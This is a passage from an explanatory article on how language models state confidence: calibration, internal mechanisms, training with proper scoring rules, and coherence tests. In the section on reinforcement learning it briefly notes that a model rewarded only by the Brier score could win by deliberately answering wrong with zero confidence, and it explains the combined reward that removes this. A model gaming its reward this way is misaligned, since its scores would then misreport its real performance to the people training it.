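| GPT-5.2 | 95 | 42.1% | 85.3% | 21 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100 | 68.4% | 92.1% | 17 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 90 | 35.6% | 78.2% | 28 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 90 | 38.9% | 81.5% | 24 |
| Qwen3-235B | 95 | 51.2% | 88.6% | 19 |
| Qwen3-30B | 100 | 55.8% | 90.3% | 15 |

The ratings the models gave most often were too high. Gemini 3.1 Pro was right on 79% of the answers it rated 100, and GPT-5.2 was right on 85% of those it rated 95.

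Some of this bunching comes from the sampling setting. Dai and Wang ran the models at temperature 0, which always selects the most likely number, and the SST-2 result shows that quite different distributions can produce the same 95. But they also found that the models hardly adjusted their ratings when the scale changed. On a scale from 60 to 100, where 60 means no confidence, a rating of 90 is three-quarters of the way up, equivalent to 75 on the usual scale. The models should have spread their ratings over the new range, but the ratings stayed clustered near the top. The models also kept favouring round numbers on scales with odd endpoints, such as 0 to 73.

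The models' ratings separated right answers from wrong ones better on a scale from 0 to 20 than on the usual one. On a measure of this separation, where 1 is ideal, Llama 4 Maverick rose from 0.82 to 0.89 and GPT-5.2 from 0.92 to 0.95. A stated 95 is therefore closer to a label for "very confident" than to a measurement accurate to the nearest point.

### Where the number comes from inside the network

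The model might base its rating on the probability of its own answer, so that an answer it was very likely to write gets a 95, or it might assess the answer separately. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) tested this in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, mainly on Google's open model Gemma 3 27B. The model first answered trivia questions and got 77% of them right. The researchers then showed it each question again with its own answer and asked it to rate its confidence by choosing one of ten phrases, from "No chance" (0 to 0.1) to "Almost certain" (0.9 to 1), without writing any reasoning.

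Kumaran and colleagues also investigated when the network computes its confidence. At every layer, a transformer holds a vector of numbers for each token, called an activation. An activation can contain information only from its own token and earlier ones. The line break after the answer comes before the request for a rating, so any confidence information in its activations must have formed without that request. The researchers compared this line break with the final colon of the prompt, after which the model writes its rating. They used the token just after the line break as a control.

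They first looked for a direction in the activations that corresponds to confidence. Using only questions the model had answered correctly, they averaged the activations from 25 it had rated most confidently and subtracted the average from 25 it had rated least confidently. Adding this vector at the line break raised the rating, and subtracting it lowered the rating. The effect there was strongest in layers 21 to 25 of the network's 62. The effect at the final colon was strongest in layers 30 to 35, and there was no effect at the control token. This suggests that information about confidence forms at the line break and moves to the colon later.

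Next they replaced the answer's input vectors with averages taken from other questions, so the network's input no longer identified the answer. Confidence fell to the lowest rating. Restoring the original activation at the line break in layer 25 alone recovered 24% of the lost confidence, while restoring the activation at the control token recovered none. They also left the answer intact and replaced only the activation at the line break with an average, which partly disrupted the ratings.

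The activation at the line break carries information about confidence that still affects the rating when it is moved to a different question. Moving an activation from a low-confidence question to a high-confidence one lowered the rating, and the reverse raised it. Moves between questions with similar ratings caused much less change. The researchers ran this test because disturbing the line break could upset the rating simply by damaging a summary of the answer stored there.

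Finally, Kumaran and colleagues blocked some tokens from taking in information from others, using a shorter prompt that asked for a digit from 0 to 9. Cutting the final colon off from the question and answer changed the rating in about 10% of cases, no more than cutting it off from the control token. Cutting the colon off from the line break changed the rating in about 21% of cases, and cutting the line break off from the answer changed it in about 20%. With the original ten-phrase prompt, cutting the colon off from the line break had no effect, which they think is because the information travelled through the many tokens in between.

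The answer's token probabilities explained little of the variance in the model's ratings. In a linear prediction, the average log-probability of the answer's tokens, recorded when the model first wrote the answer, explained 4.9% of the variance in the ratings the model gave in the same run, and 8.4% in those it gave when shown the answer again in a second run. Six summaries of the log-probabilities, including the values for the first token and the least likely token, together explained 10.0%. Activations at the line break explained a further 38%.

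The stated confidence is therefore not a direct readout of the answer's token probability. The interventions also support this, because changing the activation just before the answer, which determines the answer's first token, had no effect on the rating. But the link is stronger than the percentages suggest. The ratings from the two runs had a correlation of only 0.63, so even the model's own earlier rating explained just 40% of the variance in the later one. The 8.4% explained by the log-probability is about a fifth of that. The log-probability also covers only one wording of the answer. The probability pooled over all answers with the same meaning might be more closely related to the rating, but Kumaran and colleagues did not test this.

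They conclude that the network evaluates how well its answer fits the question. The 38% shows that the rating depends on something besides log-probabilities, but doesn't identify it. Activations contain thousands of numbers, which could also encode the topic. If the model habitually gave low ratings to its answers about obscure films, activations would predict its ratings whether or not it had assessed the answer.

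The experiments gave broadly similar results with Qwen 2.5 7B, with mathematics questions and with a 0 to 100 scale. The results were weaker on MMLU, where Gemma rated most answers highly. For Magistral Small, a model that reasons in writing, restoring or transplanting the activation at the line break affected the rating, but replacing it with an average did not. Information about confidence built up over the written reasoning and was strongest at its last token, so the model could probably get it from there instead.

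### Scoring and training stated confidence

Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022), in *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, were the first to train a language model to state calibrated confidence in its own answers. They divided arithmetic questions into types, such as adding three-digit numbers, and measured how often GPT-3 got each type right. They then fine-tuned the model on about 10,000 of its own answers, labelling each with its accuracy on that type. If GPT-3 got 61% of the questions of one type right, every answer of that type was labelled 61%. Even a correct answer to an easy question, such as 100 for "10 × 10", might get a low label, because GPT-3 does poorly on most two-digit multiplication.

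They evaluated the trained model with the mean squared error between its confidence and the outcome, which forecasters call the Brier score. If $c$ is the stated confidence and $z$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the score for one answer is $(c - z)^2$, and lower is better. If the answer has probability $p$ of being right, the expected score is

$$p(1-c)^2 + (1-p)c^2 = (c-p)^2 + p(1-p)$$

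The last term doesn't depend on $c$, so the expected score is lowest when $c = p$. Under a strictly proper scoring rule, stating the true probability gives a better expected score than stating any other number. Pretraining also uses a strictly proper rule, log loss, but applies it to predictions of the next token, not of whether an answer is right. Absolute error, $|c - z|$, is not proper. The table compares it with the Brier score for an answer that has a 70% chance of being right.

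| Stated confidence | Expected Brier score | Expected absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | 0.21 | 0.42 |
| 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| 1.0 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

A model trained to minimise absolute error would learn to claim certainty whenever it was more likely right than wrong.

Lin and colleagues trained GPT-3 to state its confidence on addition and subtraction questions, then tested it on other kinds of question. The training carried over only partly. On questions with several correct answers, such as naming a prime below 100, its stated confidence had a Brier score of 0.220, better than the normalised probability of its answer (0.374) or the same confidence for every answer (0.341). On multiplication and division, its stated confidence scored 0.155, about the same as constant confidence (0.153) and worse than the answer's probability (0.104).

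Later methods use reinforcement learning and reward the model according to a proper scoring rule. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) combines a reward for correct answers with the Brier score:

$$R = z - (c - z)^2$$

Under the Brier score alone, a model could get a perfect score by deliberately giving a wrong answer with zero confidence. The combined reward has an expected value of $p^2 - (c-p)^2$, where $p$ is the model's true chance of being right and $c$ is the probability it states. This equals $p^2$ when the model states its true chance, so a deliberate wrong answer earns 0, an answer with a 30% chance earns 0.09 on average, and one with a 70% chance earns 0.49. The model does best by giving the answer most likely to be right and stating that probability.

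In practice, the bunching described above limits how well reinforcement learning can correct a model's stated confidence. Reinforcement learning adjusts a model using only the outputs the model tries, and *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* proves that the update for each confidence value is proportional to the model's probability of producing it. If a model almost never writes 0.3, the reward barely affects how often it does. Before this training, three models gave fewer than 5% of their answers a confidence below 0.5. Training Qwen3-8B with the combined reward reduced its calibration error but did not make its confidence better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Its accuracy was 39.1% lower on a hard mathematics test than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

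The remedy in that paper, CalibSFT, changes the probabilities the model habitually states before reinforcement learning starts. It samples 50 answers to each question and gives each answer a target halfway between the model's success rate on the question and the answer's own result (1 for right, 0 for wrong). If 30 of the 50 are right, the success rate is 0.6, so right answers get a target of 0.8 and wrong ones 0.3, and the average target is still 0.6. The model then learns from equal numbers of answers for each target value, so it gets practice at writing low probabilities. After reinforcement learning with the combined reward, calibration error on mathematics tests was 8.6%, compared with 14.5% without CalibSFT. On general reasoning tests it was 18.2%, still a large error, compared with 31.2%.

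A model can also state probabilities for several answers at once. Wang, Ma and Liu (2025), in *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt*, tell the model to list every possible answer, add "None of the above" for open-ended questions, and assign probabilities that sum to 1. The most probable answer is the model's final answer. Compared with asking for one answer and one confidence, this reduced GPT-4.1's calibration error from 0.277 to 0.100 on open-ended questions and from 0.263 to 0.136 on multiple-choice ones. They also trained smaller models this way with the combined reward, replacing it with a penalty of −1 whenever the probabilities did not sum to 1. Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, likewise use reinforcement learning to make a model give several candidate answers in one reply, so that finding the less likely ones doesn't require repeated sampling.

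Some of the benefit of listing alternatives may come from scaling the probabilities to sum to 1. Wang and colleagues also let GPT-4.1 give numbers that didn't sum to 1, then divided each by the total. This gave a lower calibration error than the model's own distribution on multiple-choice questions (0.109 against 0.136) but a higher one on open-ended questions (0.125 against 0.100). As with normalised token probabilities, numbers that sum to 1 within one reply can still be incoherent across separate questions.

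### Reporting or imitating

Lin and colleagues point out that a model could be calibrated by imitating a calibrated person without sharing that person's beliefs. Its "80%" would then reflect that person's confidence rather than its own. *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?* (2024) separates calibration from faithfulness, which it defines as a match between how decisively a model words each claim and how confident the model is in it. Checking for this match requires another measure of the model's confidence. The obvious candidates are token-based measures, but they have their own defects.

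Lin and colleagues argue that GPT-3 was probably not imitating people when it stated its confidence. It is much worse at arithmetic than people are, so copying human confidence would have left it overconfident. Its training labels also came from its own accuracy. When they replaced the confidence words with arbitrary names, such as "john" and "sam", the model did slightly better. People don't use "john" to express doubt, so the model could not have learned that use from human text.

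But a stated probability can track a model's accuracy without describing any internal state of the model. Lin and colleagues trained a simple statistical model to predict GPT-3's accuracy from three features of the question: the number of digits, the operation and the number format. GPT-3's stated confidence had a much better Brier score than this simple model on multiplication and division, but its score was better by less than 0.01 on questions with several answers. A similar rule could produce much of the calibration without using any information from inside the network.

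There is some evidence from training data that models imitate the way people express confidence. Xia, Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs*, studied models whose training data is public. For each confidence statement, they retrieved ten training texts similar to the question and answer, and ten similar to the request for confidence and the reply. They estimated each text's influence by comparing how training on it would change the network with how training on the statement would. For OLMo2-13B, the texts about the question's subject were more influential 0.78 times as often as the texts about confidence, so the texts about confidence came out ahead in about 56% of comparisons. This modest difference fits a model that has learned how confident people talk. For the smaller OLMo2-7B, the ratio was 1.42, so the texts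 about the subject came out ahead more often. Xia and colleagues also warn that influence estimates for single texts can be noisy, and the search finds only texts with similar wording.

The experiments on Gemma are better evidence against pure imitation, because changing the network's internal state changed the stated confidence, which a fixed habit of writing 95 would not explain. But a model that imitates speakers well would also need an internal estimate of how confident a speaker would be after giving that answer, and the signal at the line break could be that estimate. The signal would look more like the model's own credence if it also influenced decisions in which the model never states a number, such as whether to answer or decline.

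## Whether stated probabilities obey the probability axioms

One can check a model's stated probabilities against each other without knowing how the network produces them. If a model gives 60% to rain, 40% to wind and 30% to both, the axioms require it to give 70% to "rain or wind". If it answers 80%, at least one of the four numbers is wrong, whatever the weather turns out to be.

Researchers usually ask about related events in separate conversations, so that the model cannot see its earlier answers, and then check whether the answers obey the axioms. Newer models do better on some of these tests. When they state probabilities for simple pairs of events, the strongest now rarely give "A and B" a higher probability than A. But many models' probabilities for an event and its opposite still don't sum to 100%, and consistency gets worse when a model has to weigh vague evidence instead of calculating.

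### Sums that should equal zero

Zhu and Griffiths tested GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and two sizes of Llama 2, all now old. They wrote 24 pairs of events. Half were about the weather, such as "rainy" and "cold" on a randomly selected day in England in 2025, and half were about politics and society, such as Britain and Greece each having left the EU by 2025. For each pair, they asked the models for the probability of each event, of both, of either, and of one without the other. The models had to reply with only a number between 0 and 1.

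They then combined the answers into probabilistic identities, which are sums that equal zero for any coherent set of probabilities. Two of them are

$$P(A) + P(B) - P(A \wedge B) - P(A \vee B) = 0$$

$$P(A) + P(B \wedge \neg A) - P(A \vee B) = 0$$

The second holds because "A or B" happens exactly when A happens or B happens without A. If the probability is 0.6 for rain, 0.1 for wind without rain and 0.7 for rain or wind, it gives 0.6 + 0.1 − 0.7 = 0.

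The models' answers often did not sum to zero, and the size of the error depended on the signs of the terms. Sums with equal numbers of plus and minus terms, like the first identity, were close to zero on average. Sums with one extra plus term, like the second, were too high, and sums with two extra plus terms were higher still. People's errors follow the same pattern. The larger model in each family deviated less than the smaller one, though neither was fully coherent.

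### The Bayesian Sampler

An explanation for the human pattern comes from Zhu, Sanborn and Chater (2020), in *The Bayesian Sampler*. They suppose that people estimate a probability by remembering or imagining a few cases. To judge your chance of knocking a coconut off its stand at a fair, you might picture some throws and count the hits. If you picture one throw and it hits, the plain frequency is 100%, which is absurdly confident. So, they propose, people temper the count with a prior belief that the true chance could be anything. If $M$ of $N$ imagined cases include the event, the judgment is

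$$\hat{P} = \frac{M + b}{N + 2b}$$

where $b$ is the strength of the prior. It works like $b$ extra imaginary hits and $b$ extra imaginary misses. With $b = 1$, a single successful throw gives 2/3 instead of 1.

This pulls every estimate towards 0.5, more strongly when there are few samples. *Clarifying the relationship between coherence and accuracy in probability judgments* (Zhu, Newall and colleagues, 2022) uses the same formula to explain why the people in its data overestimated small probabilities and underestimated large ones. The pull improves accuracy if the prior is about right, but it makes the estimates less coherent.

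To see the cost, let $\theta$ be the underlying probability from which the cases come. On average $M = N\theta$, so the average judgment is

$$E[\hat{P}] = \frac{N}{N+2b}\,\theta + \frac{b}{N+2b}$$

Put this into the second identity. The $\theta$ terms cancel because the underlying probabilities are coherent. Each of the three judgments also carries a constant $b/(N+2b)$, two with a plus sign and one with a minus sign, so one constant is left over:

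$$E[\text{sum}] = \frac{b}{N+2b}$$

With $N = 10$ and $b = 1$ this is 1/12, or 0.083. The rain and wind example gives the following averages.

| Event | Underlying probability | Average judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Rain | 0.60 | 0.583 |
| Wind | 0.40 | 0.417 |
| Rain and wind | 0.30 | 0.333 |
| Rain without wind | 0.30 | 0.333 |
| Wind without rain | 0.10 | 0.167 |
| Rain or wind | 0.70 | 0.667 |

The first identity equals 0.583 + 0.417 − 0.333 − 0.667 = 0, and the second equals 0.083. Adding the probabilities of rain only, wind only, and both, then subtracting the probability of "rain or wind", gives 0.167 because the expression has two more added terms than subtracted terms.

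Zhu and Griffiths point out that someone who answers 0.5 to every question produces the same pattern, with deviations of 0, 0.5 and 1 on the three sums. They say that real people rarely do this, and the models' answers varied too. But a model that hedged, by reporting five-sixths of its true estimate plus one-twelfth, would also reproduce the table exactly without sampling anything. The identities measure how strongly something pulls a model's answers towards the middle, but they can't identify the cause.

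In their second test, Zhu and Griffiths asked each question five times at temperature 1. Answers varied most near 0.5 and least near 0 or 1. The Bayesian Sampler predicts this too. With $N = 10$ and $b = 1$, it predicts a standard deviation of 0.13 for repeated judgments of an event with underlying probability 0.5, against 0.08 for an event at 0.1. A rival theory, on which people count their samples correctly except for random noise, predicts the same pattern, and they accept that the models' answers don't clearly distinguish the two theories. They prefer the Bayesian Sampler because they think next-token prediction resembles Bayesian inference. That argument assumes the text is exchangeable, which they concede may not strictly hold for tokens.

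It is also unclear what $N$ would be in a language model. At temperature 0 the model does no random sampling, so $N$ could at best represent how much information the network has about the event.

### How a sampler makes conjunction errors

If every judgment uses the same $N$, the average judgment rises with the underlying probability, so the pull towards 0.5 does not by itself make "A and B" look more likely than A. Suppose A has an underlying probability of 0.10 and "A and B" has 0.08. With $N = 10$ and $b = 1$, the average judgments are 2/12 = 0.167 for A and 1.8/12 = 0.15 for "A and B".

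Individual judgments can still come out in the wrong order. If the sampler draws ten new cases for each question, the conjunction gets the higher count by chance about 28% of the time in this example. Averaging many answers would remove these errors.

For the error to appear in the averages, the sampler has to draw fewer cases for the conjunction. With $N = 4$ for "A and B", the average judgment becomes

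$$\frac{4 \times 0.08 + 1}{4 + 2} = 0.22$$

which is higher than the 0.167 for A. It isn't implausible that a more complicated event is harder to imagine, so that people try fewer times. But it is an extra assumption. Zhu and Griffiths use the same $N$ for every event when they apply the theory to language models, so their results don't support it.

Zhu, Sanborn and Chater also describe a second way conjunction errors can arise, in which the added detail makes examples easier to think of. People guess that four pages of a novel contain more seven-letter words ending in "ing" than seven-letter words whose sixth letter is "n". That can't be right, since every word of the first kind is also of the second kind. They make this error because words ending in "ing" come to mind more easily. This explanation is nearly the opposite of the first.

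### Famous puzzles and new ones

The best-known conjunction test is Tversky and Kahneman's Linda puzzle. *Bayesian inference for psychology. Part I* quotes its description of Linda, who is 31, single, outspoken and bright, studied philosophy, and cared deeply about discrimination and social justice as a student. People judge the probability that she is a bank teller and the probability that she is a bank teller active in the feminist movement. Many rate the second as more likely, although every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

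Language models have probably read this puzzle and its solution many times, so a correct answer is weak evidence that a model follows the rule. Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues (2026), in *Are AI Decision Models Biased?*, tested this with Jev, a TypeSafe model that picks from a list of answers and returns a probability for each one instead of writing text. They asked Jev to choose the more probable of two statements in the original puzzle and in an edited version with the same structure. One statement gave a person's occupation, and the other gave the same occupation and added membership of an activist group.

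Jev chose correctly in all 500 runs of the original puzzle and incorrectly in all 500 runs of the edited one. It was confident on both versions, and on the edited puzzle it gave the correct statement a probability of 2% to 3%.

Each set of 500 runs repeats the same question, so it shows that Jev's answer is stable but tests only one puzzle. The 30 further scenarios that Imperatrice and colleagues wrote are more useful because they varied the subject, wording and language. Jev was wrong in 54% of 15,000 responses, always wrong on nine scenarios and always right on eleven. Its accuracy was 52% when the conjunction came second and 40% when it came first, and in two scenarios swapping the order of the options changed the accuracy from 0% to 100%.

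Memorisation is an obvious explanation for the contrast, but Imperatrice and colleagues say their results don't establish it. The edited puzzle might be harder for Jev, as several of the 30 scenarios evidently were. Familiar wording can also hurt a model. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) cites a finding by Binz and Schulz that GPT-3 made the usual human error on the Linda puzzle, and a study by Chadimová and colleagues in which models made fewer errors on a modified Linda puzzle after the researchers disguised its trigger words. A model may have learned the human mistake, the textbook correction, or both from its training text.

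Jev's 97% is the probability that the activist statement is the right choice, not that the person is an activist. Because Jev never assigned separate probabilities to the two statements, its errors are also not quite conjunction errors between stated probabilities.

Models that do write a number for each event have done much better on new items. In *OptimismBench*, Cho and Koshiyama (2026) asked five models for the probabilities of events and their conjunctions. In English, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash made no conjunction errors, Claude Haiku 4.5 made them in 5% of comparisons and Mistral Large in 10%. The three models tested in ten languages had similar error rates in every language. But the test had only ten sets of questions per language, and the rates are all multiples of 5%, so a single mistake would probably have moved a model from 0% to 5%.

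Jhang wrote 20 character sketches and 15 pairs of events. One sketch describes Tomasz, who spends his weekends hiking with a camera and records every bird he sees. The sketch fits the statement that he belongs to a birdwatching club, but not especially the statement that he drives a long-haul truck. GPT-6.1 Sol gave a probability of 2% that both statements are true.

He asked for the four numbers either in separate conversations or all in one reply. For each sketch, he subtracted the probability of the less likely statement from the probability of the conjunction, a difference that should never be above zero. In all four model settings he formally tested, the difference was 2.3 to 3.4 percentage points higher when he asked separately, which was less than the 5 points he had chosen in advance as large enough to matter. The increase does not necessarily mean that the models broke the rule,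 because the average difference with separate questions was still below zero for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and for one setting of Gemini 3.8 Flash.

When a model states several probabilities in one reply, it can fit the later numbers to the earlier ones, so their agreement is weaker evidence of coherent credences than agreement across separate replies. But separate replies contain more random variation, which accounts for some of the difference in agreement.

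Jhang also cites a comparison by Imannezhad and colleagues in which 18.8% of GPT-5's judgments and 58.5% of people's broke the conjunction rule. GPT-5's rate there is higher than any rate in OptimismBench, so the rate depends on which events researchers choose.

### An event and its opposite

The simplest coherence test uses two questions. Cho and Koshiyama described 60 everyday situations, such as a student preparing for an exam who is still unsure of some topics, and asked sixteen models how likely success was and, separately, how likely failure was. The two answers should sum to 100%, but on average they did not for any of the models.

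| Model | Average sum of P(success) and P(failure) |
|---|---|
| GLM-4.7-flash | 116.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 113.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 110.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 106.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 104.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92.3% |

Cho and Koshiyama's score can't distinguish optimism from pessimism, although they interpret sums above 100% as optimism and sums below it as pessimism. The score is P(success) − (100% − P(failure)), which equals the sum of the two probabilities minus 100%, so swapping them leaves it unchanged. A model that gives 70% to passing and 45% to failing scores +15, and so does a model that gives 45% to passing and 70% to failing.

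The paper's breakdown of the scores suggests a different description. GPT-5.4-mini overrated whichever outcome the question named, giving an average of about 57% to success and 56% to failure. Sonnet 4.6 underrated both outcomes, giving them about 43% and 49%.

The Bayesian Sampler doesn't predict these sums. Its pull towards 0.5 raises the smaller of two complementary probabilities by exactly as much as it lowers the larger one:

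$$\frac{N\theta + b}{N+2b} + \frac{N(1-\theta) + b}{N+2b} = 1$$

A prior biased towards "yes", for instance with two imaginary hits for every imaginary miss, could explain a sum above 1. But Opus and Sonnet would then need a bias towards "no". A neutral prior common to all the models therefore does not explain their answers in these cases.

When the situation included the probability, for example that a graduate school admits 25% of applicants, every model reported it correctly and the sums were exact. Errors appeared only when a model had to produce its own number.

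Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, ran a similar test on texts with three possible labels, such as whether a hypothesis follows from a premise, contradicts it, or does neither. They asked whether the label was X and, separately, whether it was not X. When Qwen3.8-27B wrote its probabilities, the sum of the two differed from 1 by 0.122 on average. Only 12% of the 480 pairs were off by more than 0.1, so most sums were close to 1 and a few were far from it. In 57 pairs, both probabilities were on the same side of 0.5, so a program that acted on any probability above 0.5 would have accepted both the statement and its negation or rejected both. For the same model's next-token probabilities, the average difference was 0.293.

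Jev's stated probabilities deviated from coherence by 0.064. Some of that deviation is chance, because Jev gives slightly different answers to the same question. Li, He and Li therefore asked every question twice and calculated the deviation that a perfectly coherent model with the same variation would show. Jev's deviation was about five times larger.

When asked about the three labels one at a time, Jev also gave probabilities that summed to 1.14 instead of 1. The Bayesian Sampler predicts a total above 1, and with $N = 5$ and $b = 1$ it predicts 1.14. But it also predicts that the probabilities of a label and its negation sum to exactly 1, and Jev's summed to 1.054.

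### The law of total probability

Most of these tests compare two or three simple judgments. Harder questions often turn on something unknown, and then it is natural to consider each case in turn. The law of total probability says that the answer should not depend on whether one does this:

$$P(X) = \sum_z P(z)\, P(X \mid z)$$

The law of total probability uses the same weighted average as a predictive distribution, with cases $z$ in place of hypotheses. In the single-author preprint *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) tested seven recent models on this law with 1,590 prompts each.

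One of his items is about whether a fictional textile plant will close. Careful news sources are right 85% of the time and careless ones 55% of the time, and the prompt lists the sources' track records and what they now report. The unknown is whether one source, the Vigoum Gazette, is careful. From the stated figures, the probability that it is careful works out at 0.258. The plant has a 0.114 chance of closing if the Gazette is careful and a 0.374 chance if it is careless, so

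$$0.258 \times 0.114 + 0.742 \times 0.374 = 0.307$$

In five separate conversations, Potash asked for the overall probability, the probability of each case and the probability of closing in each case. The names are invented, so a model couldn't answer from memory.

He converted the direct answer and the answer rebuilt from the cases to log-odds, which is $\ln(p/(1-p))$ for a probability $p$, and measured the gap between them. If a model answers 0.35 directly and its other numbers combine to 0.307, the gap, called the residual, is 0.195. Near 50%, a residual of 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points. Log-odds give more weight to gaps near 0 and 1, so the gap between 1% and 2% counts about as much as the gap between 33% and 50%.

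GPT-6.1 Sol had an average residual of 0.08 (1.5 percentage points), and Claude Opus 5.5 had one of 0.12 (1.9 percentage points). Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller model, had the highest, at 0.37.

#### Rewording noise and persistent incoherence

A residual could arise because a model's answers vary with the wording of the question, so that two answers disagree by chance, or because its judgments might conflict however the question is worded. Potash separated these causes by asking some questions in three wordings, such as "What is the probability that" and "How likely is it that".

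Suppose the three wordings give residuals of 0.3, −0.2 and −0.1. They average zero, so there is no sign that the underlying judgments conflict. If they give 0.25, 0.3 and 0.35, the wording hardly matters and the model contradicts itself by about 0.3 each time. In general, let $\bar{r}_i$ be the average residual of question $i$ over the three wordings and $\sigma^2$ the variance between wordings. An average of three still contains a third of the noise variance, so Potash subtracts it:

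$$\text{persistent residual} = \sqrt{\text{mean of } \bar{r}_i^{\,2} - \sigma^2/3}$$

If the noise alone explains everything, the result is about zero.

| Model | Mean residual | Rewording noise | Persistent residual | Average direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.08* | −0.01 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.34 | 0.00 | +0.01 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.27* | +0.08 |
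| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.51 | 0.21 | +0.05 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.50 | 0.28* | −0.11 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.11 | −0.07 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.64 | 0.35* | +0.14 |

An asterisk marks a persistent residual whose 95% confidence interval excludes zero. The persistent residual can exceed the mean residual, as it does for DeepSeek, because it is a root mean square, which gives large errors extra weight.

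GLM and Gemini have the same mean residual, but GLM's errors are mostly noise. Averaging over several wordings would remove much of that noise. Gemini's errors persist across wordings, so averaging would only estimate the same contradiction more precisely. DeepSeek was almost exactly right on most questions and consistently wrong on a few.

The estimates are rough because only 83 cases had three wordings. The test detected a small residual for GPT-6.1 Sol, but Opus could easily be just as incoherent, since its interval runs from 0 to 0.14.

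A model that answers 0.5 to everything would pass Potash's test perfectly whenever there are two cases, because 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5. The same model would fail the sums of Zhu and Griffiths badly. However, Potash also checked the answers against the true probabilities, which he could calculate for every item.

#### No shared direction

For every model except GLM, the persistent error was mostly specific to the question, with little overall tendency to answer too high or too low. Subtracting a fixed amount from a model's answers therefore can't correct them. Haiku's and DeepSeek's direct answers tended to be slightly higher than their rebuilt ones, and Gemini's tended to be slightly lower. Potash suggests that the errors come from how each developer trained its model rather than from a shared heuristic.

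That last step is weaker than it looks, because a common heuristic need not produce a common direction on this test. Suppose every model shrank its answers towards 0.5 as the Bayesian Sampler does. Write $\lambda$ for $N/(N+2b)$. With two cases, the direct answer would exceed the rebuilt one on average by

$$\lambda(1-\lambda)\left(P(X) - \frac{P(X \mid z_1) + P(X \mid z_2)}{2}\right)$$

The bracket is positive if X is more likely in the more probable case and negative if X is more likely in the less probable case. The same habit would therefore raise the result for some questions and lower it for others.

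The shrinkage would be small, though. For the textile plant, with $N = 10$ and $b = 1$, the formula gives a gap of less than one percentage point. Gemini's and Haiku's residuals on the hardest group of questions were 0.64 and 0.80, far too large for shrinkage of that size to explain. Potash built those questions from claims that are true only if each of their several parts is true, and described the sources' reliability in words such as "almost always correct".

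#### Where the models went wrong

When the prompt stated all the numbers and the problem was a plain calculation, every model's mean residual was at most 0.055. The probabilities the models gave to the separate cases also summed to 1, with a median error of at most 0.02. Vague wording alone produced fairly small residuals too. On fault-diagnosis questions with verbal evidence, six of the seven models stayed between 0.04 and 0.11. The large residuals came when a model had to both turn words into numbers and work through a claim with several linked parts.

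More reasoning did not make answers more coherent. GPT-6.1 Sol and Opus were the most coherent, and wrote about 400 and 500 tokens of reasoning per answer, respectively. DeepSeek wrote about 16,900 and came third. Because the models differ in many other ways, Potash also compared different wordings of the same question within each model. The wording that drew out more reasoning gave neither more nor less coherent answers.

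Direct answers with larger residuals tended to be less accurate. The rank correlation between the residual and the error of the direct answer was 0.40 to 0.62 in every model, and direct answers with a residual above 0.5 had 2.2 to 4.8 times the error of those with a residual below 0.1. One can calculate a residual without knowing the truth, so it can help identify answers that are likely to be less accurate. Part of the correlation is arithmetic, because two estimates of the same quantity that are far apart can't both be close to the true value.

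The residual doesn't show which estimate to trust. On the questions where Gemini was most incoherent, the rebuilt answer was closer to the truth 64% of the time, but for Haiku the figure was only 28%. Over all questions, the rebuilt answer was more accurate than the direct one 39% to 49% of the time, depending on the model. Breaking a hard question into cases, as human forecasters are often advised to do, did not make these models more accurate in general.

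### Arbitrage against a forecaster

Errors from violating different probability identities are hard to compare. One way to put them on a single scale is to treat the forecasts as prices and calculate how much a trader could make from them without risk. This is the idea behind the Dutch book.

Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.60 that the plant closes. Asked separately, it gives 0.5 that the Gazette is careful, 0.7 that the plant closes if the Gazette is careful, and 0.3 that it closes if the Gazette is careless. These three answers imply a probability of closing of 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.50, which is 0.10 less than the direct answer. A trader can profit from that difference. They sell the model a ticket for 0.60 that pays 1 if the plant closes. They buy from the model two conditional tickets on closing, one for each case, at 0.70 and 0.30, each refunded if its condition turns out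 false. They also buy four-tenths of a ticket on the Gazette being careful, for 0.20.

| Trader's gains and losses | Gazette careful | Gazette careless |
|---|---|---|
| Ticket on closing, sold | +0.60 | +0.60 |
| Conditional ticket that stands | −0.70 | −0.30 |
| Four-tenths of a ticket on "careful" | −0.20 + 0.40 | −0.20 |
| Total | +0.10 | +0.10 |

If the plant closes, the trader pays out 1 on the first ticket and collects 1 on the conditional ticket still in force, so the two payments cancel. The trader gains 0.10 in every case, which is the gap between the model's two answers.

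A scoring rule can also measure, without bets, how far probabilities are from obeying the axioms. Suppose a forecaster gives 0.7 to rain and 0.5 to no rain. Subtracting 0.1 from each gives 0.6 and 0.4, which sum to 1. This lowers the summed Brier score from 0.34 to 0.32 if it rains and from 0.74 to 0.72 if it doesn't, an improvement of 0.02 either way. In general, if two such probabilities miss a sum of 1 by $e$, the guaranteed improvement is $e^2/2$, so one large miss counts for more than several small ones with the same total.

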